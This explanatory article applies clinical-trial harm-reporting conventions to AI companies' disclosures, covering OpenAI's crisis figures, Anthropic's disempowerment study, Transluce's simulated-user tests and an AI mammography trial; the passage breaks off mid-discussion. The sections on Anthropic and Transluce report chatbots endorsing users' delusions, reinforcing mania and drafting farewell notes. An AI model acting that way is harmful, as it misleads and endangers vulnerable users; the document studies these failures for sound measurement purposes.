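# Reporting the harms of AI systems with measures from clinical trials

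## How medicine measures and reports harm

Clinical trials are experiments on people that test whether a treatment works and what harm it does. Over several decades, doctors, statisticians and journal editors have settled on conventions for how to count harmful events, what to compare the count with, and what to put in the published report. Companies that make AI systems now publish figures on harm to their users, in forms that vary from one company to the next. Some of medicine's conventions might make those figures easier to interpret. To judge whether they would, a reader needs to know a few terms and roughly how evidence about a drug's harms builds up.

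### One drug, from first volunteers to general use

Suppose a company has developed a tablet to prevent migraine. In phase I of testing, it gives the tablet to forty healthy volunteers, mainly to find a dose that people can tolerate. In phase II, it gives the tablet to two hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. Harms that affect a large share of people show up in these early phases. If the tablet makes one person in five vomit, testing it on forty volunteers is enough to reveal the problem. Phase III is the large trial that a regulator mostly relies on when deciding whether to license the drug. In this example, it enrols 2,000 people with migraine, all of whom sleep normally, and a computer randomly assigns each of them to take either the tablet or a placebo (a dummy pill) for twelve weeks.

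Suppose that 60 of the 1,000 people on the tablet develop insomnia over twelve weeks. Their *risk* of insomnia, meaning the share of the group who develop it in that time, is 6%. To estimate how much of this is due to the tablet, you need a *comparison group*, here the 1,000 people on placebo, who show what would have happened without the drug. If 40 of them also develop insomnia, the tablet accounts for roughly 20 of the 60 cases, allowing for chance, but nobody can tell which 20.

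Medicine distinguishes adverse events from adverse reactions. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Kim, Oh and Jeong, 2026) defines an *adverse event* as any untoward medical occurrence associated in time with the use of a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it. A participant who breaks an ankle on an icy step in week five has had an adverse event. An *adverse reaction* is a harmful response that someone at least reasonably suspects the medicine caused, such as a rash that appears an hour after each tablet and fades when the patient stops taking them. Investigators should record both, because if the tablet makes people dizzy, an excess of broken ankles in one group may be the first sign of it.

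So a trial of this size can reliably measure a common harm that appears quickly and that the investigators asked about. It misses other harms for several reasons.

Some harms are too rare for a trial to detect reliably. If the tablet destroys the liver of one user in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that a trial with 1,000 people taking it will contain no such case. Finding zero cases among 1,000 people is still compatible with a true risk of about 3 in 1,000. For this reason, Ioannidis, Evans and colleagues (2004) argue in *Better Reporting of Harms in Randomized Trials* that "safety" should mean good evidence that harm is absent, but that authors often use the word when they merely lack evidence of harm.

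Other harms appear after the investigators have stopped looking. Heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, can set off a dangerous clotting disorder 5 to 14 days after treatment starts. Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues (2023), in *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration*, describe a trial whose investigators checked surgical patients for the disorder on days 1 to 5 after their operations. Researchers who later pooled the evidence had to leave that trial out.

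Trials can miss harms that investigators don't look for. Investigators can wait for participants to report problems (passive surveillance) or question and test everyone on a schedule (active surveillance), and this choice can affect the number of reported harms more than the drug does. Ioannidis and colleagues give an example from trials of anti-inflammatory painkillers. Early trials compared the older painkillers with placebo. Later trials, which compared them with newer ones designed to cause less stomach damage, reported more than ten times as many ulcers. The later investigators had examined participants' stomachs with a camera at regular intervals and used a more sensitive definition of an ulcer.

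Trial participants also tend to be healthier than the patients who eventually take the drug. Many trials enrol people who have the disease being treated and few other health problems, but after licensing, the drug goes to people who have several illnesses and take several other medicines. A few trials begin with a "run-in" period, in which everyone takes the drug and those who react badly leave before random assignment. Unless the published results include those departures, they understate the drug's harms.

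After the regulator licenses the tablet, two million people take it. At a risk of one in 10,000, about 200 of them will lose their livers. Doctors start to notice, and some send a *spontaneous report*, an unprompted account of a suspected harm, to a national scheme such as the United Kingdom's Yellow Card system. These reports can reveal harms that investigators did not ask about. But because nobody knows how many people took the drug without trouble, the reports alone are not enough to calculate a risk.

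Reports of suspected side effects are also hard to interpret because of the *background rate*, which is how often an event happens in a population regardless of the drug. If two in every thousand people of the users' age have a heart attack each year, then two million users will have about 4,000 heart attacks a year even if the drug has no effect on the heart. Some of these will happen in the week after a user's first tablet, and the family will understandably connect the two. A thousand such reports could therefore come from a harmful drug or a harmless one. To find out which, researchers use further trials after licensing (phase IV), large databases of health records, and case-control studies, which compare the past drug use of people who had the event with that of similar people who did not.

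*Prevalence* is the share of people who have a condition in a given period, and *incidence* is the rate at which new cases arise. If 300,000 of the two million users have insomnia in March, the prevalence is 15%, but that includes people who had slept badly for years before they first took the drug. If 34,000 of the 1.7 million others develop insomnia during the month, the incidence is 2% a month. Prevalence may be high only because poor sleepers get migraines and so take the drug. Incidence better reflects the drug's possible effect, though it too needs a comparison group.

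### Why trial reports neglected harm

Randomised trials are unusually well suited to studying harm because they already have a comparison group, but for a long time researchers made poor use of it when they wrote up their trials. Loke and Derry (2001), in *Reporting of adverse drug reactions in randomised controlled trials*, found that safety data took up a median of 5.8% of the Results and Discussion sections of trial reports. Junqueira and colleagues cite a finding that more than half of the deaths and suicides in trials of psychiatric drugs were missing from the published reports.

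Investigators often had data on harms that their journal articles left out. *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* compares 202 journal articles with the entries for the same trials in the public US registry. The entries listed all serious adverse events by trial group for 99% of the trials, while the articles did so for 63%. *Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies* (Golder, Loke and colleagues, 2016) reviews 28 similar comparisons. A median of 46% of published documents contained any information on adverse events, compared with 95% of the matching unpublished documents. Someone who read only the publications would have missed a median of 64% of the events.

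Two points soften this mostly damning evidence. Golder and colleagues acknowledge that researchers are more likely to publish a comparison of published and unpublished data when the gap is large, so the available comparisons may overstate the usual gap. And when reviewers added the unpublished data to their pooled estimates, the estimates usually became more precise without changing direction. Journal readers mainly missed the number and range of harms, and were less often misled about a particular harm.

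Trials report harms less well than benefits largely because of how they are designed. Investigators usually choose a trial's size so that it can detect one main outcome, normally a benefit. A trial big enough to show that a tablet prevents migraines may be far too small to show that it damages livers. The benefit is also a single outcome agreed on in advance, while the harms are many and varied, some are unforeseen, and they must all fit into a few journal pages. Motive also plays a part. Ioannidis and colleagues open with a remark from a medical editorial that reporting harms may bring "more trouble and discredit" than the glory of reporting benefits.

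Authors also had a lot of freedom to choose how to report harms after seeing the results. They commonly listed only the events that affected at least 5% of participants. Under that rule, the imaginary tablet's insomnia stays in the report, but a harm that the tablet raises from 1% to 4% is left out. Others listed only statistically significant differences, which excludes nearly everything when a trial is too small to detect most harms. Grouping events can hide harms less noticeably, for example by counting a few cases of serious bleeding in a large category that also contains bruises. Some authors gave no figures and wrote that patients had tolerated the drug well.

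### The CONSORT Harms guidance

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is a checklist of what the report of a randomised trial should contain. A group of researchers and journal editors first published it in 1996, and more than 500 medical journals have endorsed it. The 2001 version had a single line on adverse events. In 2004, Ioannidis and colleagues added an extension with ten recommendations on harm. Junqueira and colleagues later replaced the extension with CONSORT Harms 2022, which rewords thirteen items of the main checklist and adds three.

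Most of the rewording applies the same reporting standards to harms as to benefits. Authors should state which harms they set out to measure and give the *case definition* of each, the written rule that decides whether an event counts. They should say what instrument they used and when, and whether they checked every participant or relied on participants to report harms themselves. For each group, they should give the number of people analysed, the result, and the absolute and relative size of the difference. A trial of albiglutide, a diabetes drug, shows why both are useful. Severe episodes of low blood sugar affected 0.7% of people on the drug and 1.2% of those on placebo, a relative reduction of 44% and an absolute reduction of half a percentage point.

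Authors should also state whether they are counting people or events. If a report gives only the number of people affected, a group of ten participants who each had one headache is reported the same way as a group of ten who had a headache every day.

Under the three new items, authors should explain how they found harms they had not planned to measure, say why they left out any outcome and where its data are, and report zero counts. Without the zero counts, a reader cannot tell a harm that never occurred from one that nobody checked for. Junqueira and colleagues also advise against the words "safe" and "side effect", the latter partly because patient representatives felt that it plays down harm.

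The 2004 guidance changed reporting little, at least at first. Junqueira and colleagues drew on 13 earlier reviews covering 522 trials, in which compliance with the 2004 items ranged from 9% to 69%. Trials published after 2004 did only slightly better than those published before. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a later review of 184 drug trials from 2015 and 2016, all in leading journals, of which 28% still gave no details of how the investigators had collected data on harm.

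One plausible reason harms were reported poorly is that the guidance on them was in a separate document, which few journals mentioned to their authors. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) includes the harms items in the main checklist. This may help, since reports in journals that endorse CONSORT are more complete on 25 of 27 checklist items than reports in other journals, although Hopewell and colleagues note that this doesn't prove endorsement is the cause. The checklist also covers only what trials report, so it can't recover harms that a trial missed, such as those that occurred on day 10 when monitoring stopped on day 5.

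### Four conventions that might carry over to AI

Four of medicine's conventions are the most likely candidates for reporting harm from AI systems. The *absolute risk difference* is the risk among people exposed minus the risk among comparable people not exposed. It is meant to prevent percentages from sounding dramatic or reassuring only because the starting risk is missing. The *number needed to harm* converts that difference into the number of people who must be exposed for one extra person to be harmed, which is meant to be easier to picture than a small risk. *Pre-registration* means filing a study's outcomes and analysis in a dated public record before anyone sees the data, so that researchers cannot quietly report only the results that suit them. *Adverse-event reports*, which doctors, patients and companies send in from ordinary use, are meant to catch harms that studies were not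 designed to detect.

Medicine developed all four conventions for products with a known dose, a fixed composition and a placebo to test them against. A chatbot has none of these, so it is unclear whether the conventions would still improve how companies and researchers report the harms of AI systems.

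## What AI companies publish about harm to their users

Whether medicine's conventions would improve AI companies' figures depends on what those figures already contain. Four disclosures published between October 2025 and October 2026 cover much of the range of published figures. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has estimated how many users show signs of a mental health crisis and separately reported how teenagers use the product. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, have searched conversations for signs that Claude was distorting users' beliefs or decisions. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, has tested models from eight developers on simulated users. Most of the results are percentages with very different denominators.

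### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT's users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers three problems: psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. Psychosis is losing touch with reality, and mania is a state of abnormally high energy and poor judgement. For each problem, OpenAI wrote a detailed guide, or "taxonomy", to what such conversations look like and how the model should respond. The guides work much like a trial's case definitions.

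| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users active in a given week who show signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages with signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired responses in real use, compared with GPT-5 as of August 2025 | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired responses as rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
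| Share of test responses that an automated grader passed, earlier GPT-5 and new GPT-5 | 27% and 92% | 77% and 91% | 50% and 97% |

The first row counts users who showed a warning sign during the week, which is well short of a diagnosis. OpenAI cautiously describes these signs as "possible signs" of an emergency related to psychosis or mania, "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", and "potentially heightened" attachment to ChatGPT.

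The message shares are lower because a user in crisis also sends many ordinary messages. Suppose 10,000 people each send 50 messages in a week, and seven of those people show possible signs of psychosis or mania in about seven messages each. The shares would then match OpenAI's figures of 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. Quoting only the message share would make the problem sound seven times smaller.

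For suicide, the two rows also use different definitions. The user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure covers the much broader category of explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Someone who hints at wanting to die but mentions no plan could add to the message figure but not to the user figure.

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is about 1.2 million. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported that "millions of people" each week send messages suggesting emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. The published figures can't confirm this, because OpenAI notes that some users appear in more than one category but doesn't give the size of the overlap. The total would be about 2.4 million if nobody appeared in both the emotional dependence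 and self-harm groups, and 1.2 million if the groups were identical.

### Why these shares cannot show what ChatGPT caused

All three user shares are prevalences, so they include people who were suicidal, psychotic or lonely before they used ChatGPT, as well as anyone it made worse. OpenAI points out that emotional distress exists in every society, so any product with enough users will have some who are in crisis. This is a good reason not to read 0.15% as the share of users harmed, but it is not evidence that ChatGPT is harmless.

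If 1,500 of a million weekly users showed signs of suicidal planning, OpenAI would publish a rate of 0.15%. Perhaps 1,800 would have been in that state without ChatGPT, and the chatbot persuaded 300 of them to call a friend. Or perhaps only 1,200 would have been in that state, and the chatbot pushed another 300 into it. The published rate would be the same whether ChatGPT had prevented 300 crises or caused 300.

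A change in the share of users who are suicidal doesn't show whether ChatGPT is helping or harming them. If the number of users doubled because people joined to get help with spreadsheets, and none of the new users was suicidal, the share would halve without anyone feeling better. If ChatGPT became better at comforting people, more people in crisis might come back each week, and the share would rise because the product had improved.

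The shares are still useful because they indicate roughly how many people in serious trouble are reading ChatGPT's answers, and so how much depends on the quality of those answers. A company needs that number to decide how much to spend on crisis safeguards, even if it doesn't know who caused the crises.

### OpenAI's cuts in undesired responses

OpenAI's main claim was that it had reduced undesired responses by 65% to 80%. A response counts as undesired if it does "not fully comply with desired behavior" under the taxonomies. By this definition, an answer that comforts a suicidal user but leaves out a helpline number could count the same as one that encourages suicide. OpenAI measured what the model wrote, and the post contains no data on what happened to the users afterwards. This is like a hospital auditing whether its doctors followed treatment guidelines without checking how the patients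 did.

Better answers probably help people, so the size of the improvement matters. OpenAI measured it in three ways that are hard to combine because the comparisons differ. The 65% to 80% figures come from real use and compare the new model with the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August 2025. Clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model. The automated tests compared it with an earlier GPT-5, but on conversations that OpenAI picked because models tend to fail on them. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary use. For real use, it gives the percentage reduction in bad answers but not the starting rate, so readers can't work out how many bad answers the update prevented.

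The clinicians rated 1,814 responses and agreed with each other on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Random disagreement would tend to obscure the difference between two models, making the 39% to 52% reductions understate the real improvement, so I would worry more about systematic bias.

The raters belonged to a network that OpenAI had set up, and some members of that network also wrote ideal responses for the company. OpenAI does not say in the post whether the raters knew which model had written each answer.

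OpenAI adds that its estimates "may change materially" as its definitions, methods and users change, and that later measurements may not be directly comparable with these. If the share for suicidal planning fell to 0.10%, for example, it could mean that fewer users were suicidal or that OpenAI had narrowed the definition. OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations by running the old and new methods on the same week of conversations and publishing both results.

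### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a less clinical kind of harm in about 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. For example, a user might ask Claude to write a break-up message, send it unchanged and then feel that somebody else wrote it.

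A transcript rarely reveals what a user truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales:

- Reality distortion potential is severe if, for example, Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot.
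- Value judgement distortion potential is severe if the user systematically hands moral judgements to Claude.
- Action distortion potential is severe if the user hands over many decisions and actions across different parts of life.

Severe reality distortion potential was the most common of these, at 0.076% of conversations. The other two each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. The researchers estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

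They also rated how vulnerable the user seemed, and found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300. This figure can't be used with OpenAI's 0.15% to judge whether Claude's users are in worse shape than ChatGPT's, because it is a share of conversations and OpenAI's is a share of weekly users. Anthropic's category also includes people facing domestic violence or financial collapse, as well as those who are suicidal.

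The overall rates also depend heavily on what people use Claude for. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential on at least one scale, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all use. If many programmers switched to another product, Claude's overall rate would rise even if the remaining conversations stayed the same. The researchers also publish rates by topic, which are less affected by changes in what people use Claude for.

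The study's measure of "actualised disempowerment" comes closer to counting harm. The researchers looked for signs in the conversation that the user had adopted a false belief (actualised reality distortion) or acted against their own values (actualised action distortion). They found the first in 0.048% of conversations and the second in 0.018%. Some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of beliefs that Claude had endorsed. Others had sent messages that Claude drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

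These cases resemble suspected adverse reactions in medicine, because something bad happened and there is a reason to connect it with the product, but the connection is uncertain. The researchers found that users commonly sought validation for their beliefs and then built on Claude's replies, so some might have reached the same conclusions without it.

Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actualised disempowerment are probably too low, because a person who regrets a message days later may never return to the conversation to mention it. That seems right about missed cases, but false alarms from the rating model would push the figures up. The published margin of error for actualised reality distortion, 0.045% to 0.052%, is narrow because the sample is very large. It accounts for chance variation in which conversations the researchers sampled, but not for mistakes in rating them.

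The check on those ratings was fairly lenient. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level severity scale. A conversation that the model rated severe and a person rated moderate therefore counted as agreement, even though the main figures depend on the boundary between those two levels. The researchers caution against treating the results as precise estimates. They have published their prompts and rating scales, so another company could run the same count on its own chatbot.

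To look for a trend, the researchers rated more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers do not attribute the rise to the new models. A change in topics can't fully explain it, because rates also went up within the riskiest topics. But the people giving feedback may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

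Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. A company that relied on satisfaction ratings would therefore probably miss this kind of harm.

### OpenAI's report on teenagers

On 7 October 2026, OpenAI published its first report on teenage use, seven weeks after announcing ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra protections for users under 18. OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* presents them as "early progress". According to a Reuters story in Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and less than 2% use it for more than three hours straight. In nearly half of the conversations with a reminder to take a break, the teenager took a break or ended the chat within five minutes.

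None of these figures measures harm. The first two describe exposure, which is roughly equivalent to a drug's dose. Dose is useful to know, especially if harm is concentrated among heavy users, but an average can obscure those users. Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) describes a study of young people's use of generative AI in which the mean was 2.37 minutes a day and the median was 0.18 minutes, or about 11 seconds. Most users spent almost no time on the apps, and a minority accounted for most of the use. OpenAI's average could reflect similarly uneven use.

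The 2% figure is more informative about heavy use, although 2% of every million teenagers would still be 20,000. The Reuters story also doesn't give the period the figure covers. If nearly 2% of teenagers have a three-hour session on any given day, many more will have had one over several weeks.

OpenAI offered the break-reminder figure as a sign that its safeguards were working. To judge that, you would need to know how often teenagers stop within five minutes when no reminder appears. If 45% of equally long conversations end that soon anyway, the reminder achieves very little. OpenAI could find out by withholding the reminder from randomly selected conversations.

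It is also difficult to identify which users are teenagers. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Teens*, the teen version switches on for accounts identified as belonging to someone under 18, and predictions of a user's age can change. Any figures based on those accounts would leave out a 15-year-old whom the system classified as an adult. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether teenagers misclassified this way use ChatGPT more heavily than other teenagers.

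OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, building skills or productivity in a single week. The same teenagers may also be using it for company or comfort. *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), a Pew Research Center survey of American teenagers, found that 54% had used chatbots for help with schoolwork and 12% had received emotional support from them. The survey covers all chatbots and includes teenagers who use none, so its percentages are not directly comparable with OpenAI's. But the 12% is a better guide than OpenAI's figure to how many teenagers might be affected if a chatbot handled distress badly.

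On the day OpenAI released its figures, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media published a much less favourable assessment. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, by the group's Youth AI Safety Institute, reports tests with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the teen version launched. ChatGPT consistently refused explicit sexual roleplay. But when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, the parent accounts received no alerts.

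OpenAI objected that linking accounts and activating alerts can take hours, so much of the testing may have finished before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, as Geo News reports. A dozen or so accounts are enough to show that the alerts can fail, but far too few to show how often they fail for real families. To show how often, OpenAI would need to publish the share of dangerous conversations that led to an alert and how long each alert took. OpenAI has promised new evaluations for users under 18, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*.

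### Transluce's simulated users

In August 2026, Transluce published an evaluation of 77 variants of AI models, released between May 2024 and July 2026 by developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Transluce wrote profiles of 157 imaginary users, many of them deliberately difficult cases, and had software play them in more than 50,000 conversations about suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Automated judges then checked the models' replies for 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Transluce says that half of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis and that the other half are more exploratory.

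The same simulated user can talk to every model, so differences between models can't come from differences in who uses them, the problem that makes real-world shares so hard to compare. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce found almost no cases in which recent models endorsed or facilitated suicide, but the models still helped with some requests that looked like ordinary writing tasks, such as farewell notes or fiction apparently about the user's own death.

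This is good evidence that the newer models behave better in the situations Transluce tested. But their rates of reinforcing delusions, 2% to 36%, may not hold in real conversations with people in crisis, because Transluce designed many of the simulated users to be hard cases. The simulated conversations were also fairly short, averaging about 20 messages. In the Claude data, one pattern of severe reality distortion, in which Claude confirmed users' fears of persecution, typically ran to 30 or 50 exchanges or more. A model could therefore do well in Transluce's tests and still reinforce delusions later in a conversation.

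Transluce could access the older models only through the developers' API, the interface that lets other software use a model. The consumer apps of the time may have had different safeguards, so the public may have experienced a larger or smaller improvement than Transluce measured.

Transluce depended on the companies for some of its access. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about real conversations, which made the simulations more realistic. Both companies and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce access to compare the APIs with the consumer apps. Transluce has published a template of the legal agreements it signed, along with the transcripts and more than a million judging results. Outsiders who doubt a score can therefore read the conversation and grade it again, which they can't do with the companies' own figures.

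### The disclosures compared

The table lists OpenAI's percentages of users separately from its reductions in undesired responses because they have different denominators. None of the disclosures includes a group of similar people who did not use the chatbot, so none can show how much harm the chatbot added or prevented.

| Disclosure | Denominator | Period | Comparison group | Harm or warning sign? | Who checked it |
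|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, users in distress | Weekly active users; all messages | A given week, published October 2025 | None | Warning signs | OpenAI, with outside experts reviewing its definitions |
| OpenAI, undesired responses | Responses in sensitive conversations, real or chosen as tests | Around August to October 2025 | Earlier models | Neither; quality of the model's answers | OpenAI, and clinicians from its own network for 1,814 responses |
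| Sharma and colleagues | About 1.5 million Claude conversations | 12 to 19 December 2025 | None without Claude | Mostly warning signs, with some apparent harm | The researchers, who compared a sample of the model's ratings with human ones |
| OpenAI, teenage use | Teenage users; conversations with a break reminder | Published October 2026 | None | Neither; amount of use and response to reminders | OpenAI; Common Sense Media tested the safeguards, not these figures |
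| Transluce | More than 50,000 simulated conversations | Models released May 2024 to July 2026 | Other models facing the same imaginary users | Warning signs in the model's behaviour; no real users | Transluce, with clinical experts and human checks; the data are public |

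## Absolute risk differences and relative reductions

OpenAI reported that an update cut undesired responses about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it did not publish the starting rate, which determines how many such responses the update prevented. If 20% of responses were undesired before the update, a 65% cut would leave 7% and prevent 1,300 undesired responses in every 10,000. If the starting rate was 1%, the same cut would prevent 65 in every 10,000.

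### The formulas

Suppose that researchers follow a group of chatbot users and a comparison group of similar people who don't use the chatbot. Over six months, 0.6% of the users and 0.4% of the comparison group have a mental health crisis. If p₁ is the risk among users and p₀ is the risk in the comparison group, the usual measures are:

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute risk difference | p₁ − p₀ | 0.2 percentage points, or 20 more people per 10,000 |
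| Risk ratio | p₁ ÷ p₀ | 1.5 |
| Relative risk increase | (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₀ | 50% |
| Relative risk reduction, for an exposure that lowers risk | (p₀ − p₁) ÷ p₀ | Does not apply, because the risk went up |

If the two groups are alike, a journalist could accurately write either that the chatbot raises the risk of a crisis by half or that it causes a crisis in an extra 20 people in every 10,000, but the first version sounds much worse.

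Calculating the risk difference from the risk ratio requires the comparison group's risk, p₀, because the difference equals p₀ × (ratio − 1). With a ratio of 1.5, a chatbot would harm 1,000 extra people per 50,000 if the comparison risk were 4%, but only one extra person per 50,000 if it were 0.004%.

Relative changes also depend on which risk is the baseline. If one update to a product raises its risk from 0.4% to 0.6% and the next returns it to 0.4%, the risk has risen by 50% and then fallen by 33%.

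### OpenAI's test scores

The same arithmetic works for test scores. On OpenAI's automated test of conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of responses that complied with its guidelines rose from 77% to 91%. Failures therefore fell from 23% to 9%, an absolute drop of 14 percentage points and a relative drop of 61%. The same change is an 18% relative increase in compliant responses.

| Test conversations | Failures, earlier GPT-5 and new GPT-5 | Absolute fall | Relative fall |
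|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% and 9% | 14 points | 61% |
| Psychosis or mania | 73% and 8% | 65 points | 89% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% and 3% | 47 points | 94% |

The model improved most on psychosis and mania when measured by the fall in percentage points, but most on emotional reliance when measured by the relative fall.

OpenAI chose hard conversations to leave room for measuring progress, so none of these figures is a user's risk. A person who talks to ChatGPT about suicide doesn't have a 9% chance of getting a bad answer, let alone of being harmed.

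The absolute difference between two models depends on the choice of test cases, and adding easy cases affects it more than the relative reduction. If OpenAI's suicide scores came from 1,000 hard conversations and the company added 1,000 easy ones that both models pass, failures would fall from 11.5% to 4.5% instead of from 23% to 9%. The drop would be 7 points instead of 14, but the relative reduction would still be 61%.

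The relative reduction on a test doesn't reliably predict the reduction in real use. For suicide and self-harm, the test showed a 61% reduction, close to the 65% that OpenAI estimated for real conversations. For psychosis and mania, the test showed an 89% reduction, but the estimate for real conversations was 65%.

### A 12% reduction in the Swedish mammography trial

Unlike OpenAI's figures, a large trial of AI in breast cancer screening includes a comparison group and both underlying rates. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned almost 106,000 Swedish women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, an AI system sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and highlighted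 suspicious areas. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which screening doesn't detect and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of the last one.

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), a news item supplied by The Lancet, opens by reporting that AI-supported screening "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. The counts appear further down. There were 82 interval cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group and 93 among 52,872 in the control group. That is 1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76 per 1,000, a difference of 0.21 per 1,000, or about two women in every 10,000.

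The news item omits the uncertainty in the 12% figure. Gommers and colleagues give a risk ratio of 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval (a range that allows for chance) of 0.65 to 1.18. The results are therefore compatible with anything from a 35% reduction in interval cancers to an 18% increase, so "reduces" is too strong a word. *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, in The ASCO Post, gives the interval in absolute terms as 0.70 fewer cancers per 1,000 women to 0.28 more.

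The trial still met its aim, which was to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse than standard screening. The upper end of the interval was 18% worse, just inside that limit. The limit is easier to judge as an absolute difference. Twenty percent of 1.76 per 1,000 is about 0.35, so the investigators were prepared to accept up to 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women. Whether that is reasonable depends on what screening programmes gain, such as the 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload that the trial had found earlier.

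Readers could also misunderstand a second figure in the news item. Screening detected 81% of the cancers in the AI group and 74% in the control group, which ecancer calls "a 9% increase". This is a relative increase, but many people would take it to mean nine percentage points. The more exact figures, 80.5% and 73.8%, differ by 6.7 points. If ecancer had compared the shares of cancers that screening did not detect, it could have reported a 26% reduction.

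That 26% would mostly reflect the larger number of cancers detected at screening in the AI group, 338 compared with 262, which made interval cancers a smaller share of the total. It would not mean that a quarter fewer women had an interval cancer.

### How readers understand the formats

*Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* (Akl and colleagues, 2011) is a review from Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. It pools 35 experimental studies, with 83 comparisons, of how health professionals or members of the public respond to the same effect shown as a relative risk reduction, an absolute risk reduction or a number needed to treat (NNT). The NNT is the number of people who must take a treatment for one of them to benefit. For example, a drug that lowers the risk of a hip fracture from 10% to 5% has a relative reduction of 50%,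 an absolute reduction of 5 percentage points and an NNT of 20.

The table gives the differences between formats in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large. A positive number means the first format scored higher.

| Formats compared | How well people understood it | How large the effect seemed | How persuasive it was |
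|---|---|---|---|
| Relative and absolute reduction | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Relative reduction and NNT | 0.73 | 1.15 | 0.65 |
| Absolute reduction and NNT | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.05 |

In the Cochrane review, relative reductions made the same effect seem larger and persuaded more people than absolute reductions did. But people understood absolute reductions no better than relative ones, so better comprehension is not a good reason to switch. Cochrane instead argues on logical grounds that readers cannot fairly weigh benefits against harms if they only have relative figures. An important gap is that none of the studies in the review measured what people went on to do.

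The finding on persuasion is supported by a more recent review of 101 studies of the public, *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025). In 14 of 17 findings, people were more inclined to act when they saw a relative reduction than when they saw the two risks or the difference between them. The other three showed no significant effect.

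There is much less good evidence on comprehension. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues' *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (2025) found most of it too weak or too sparse to support firm advice. One of the few strong results was that people calculate differences more easily from rates with a round denominator, such as 12 in 100, than from percentages or from rates like "1 in 8".

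Most of these experiments used hypothetical treatments. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) tested a real story on the BBC News website about a link between eating mushrooms and a lower risk of mild cognitive impairment. Some readers were told that mushrooms lowered the risk by 50%. Others were told that about 9 in 100 people who ate plenty of mushrooms had the condition, compared with 19 in 100 who ate few. The analysis followed a pre-registered plan and used answers from 1,093 readers.

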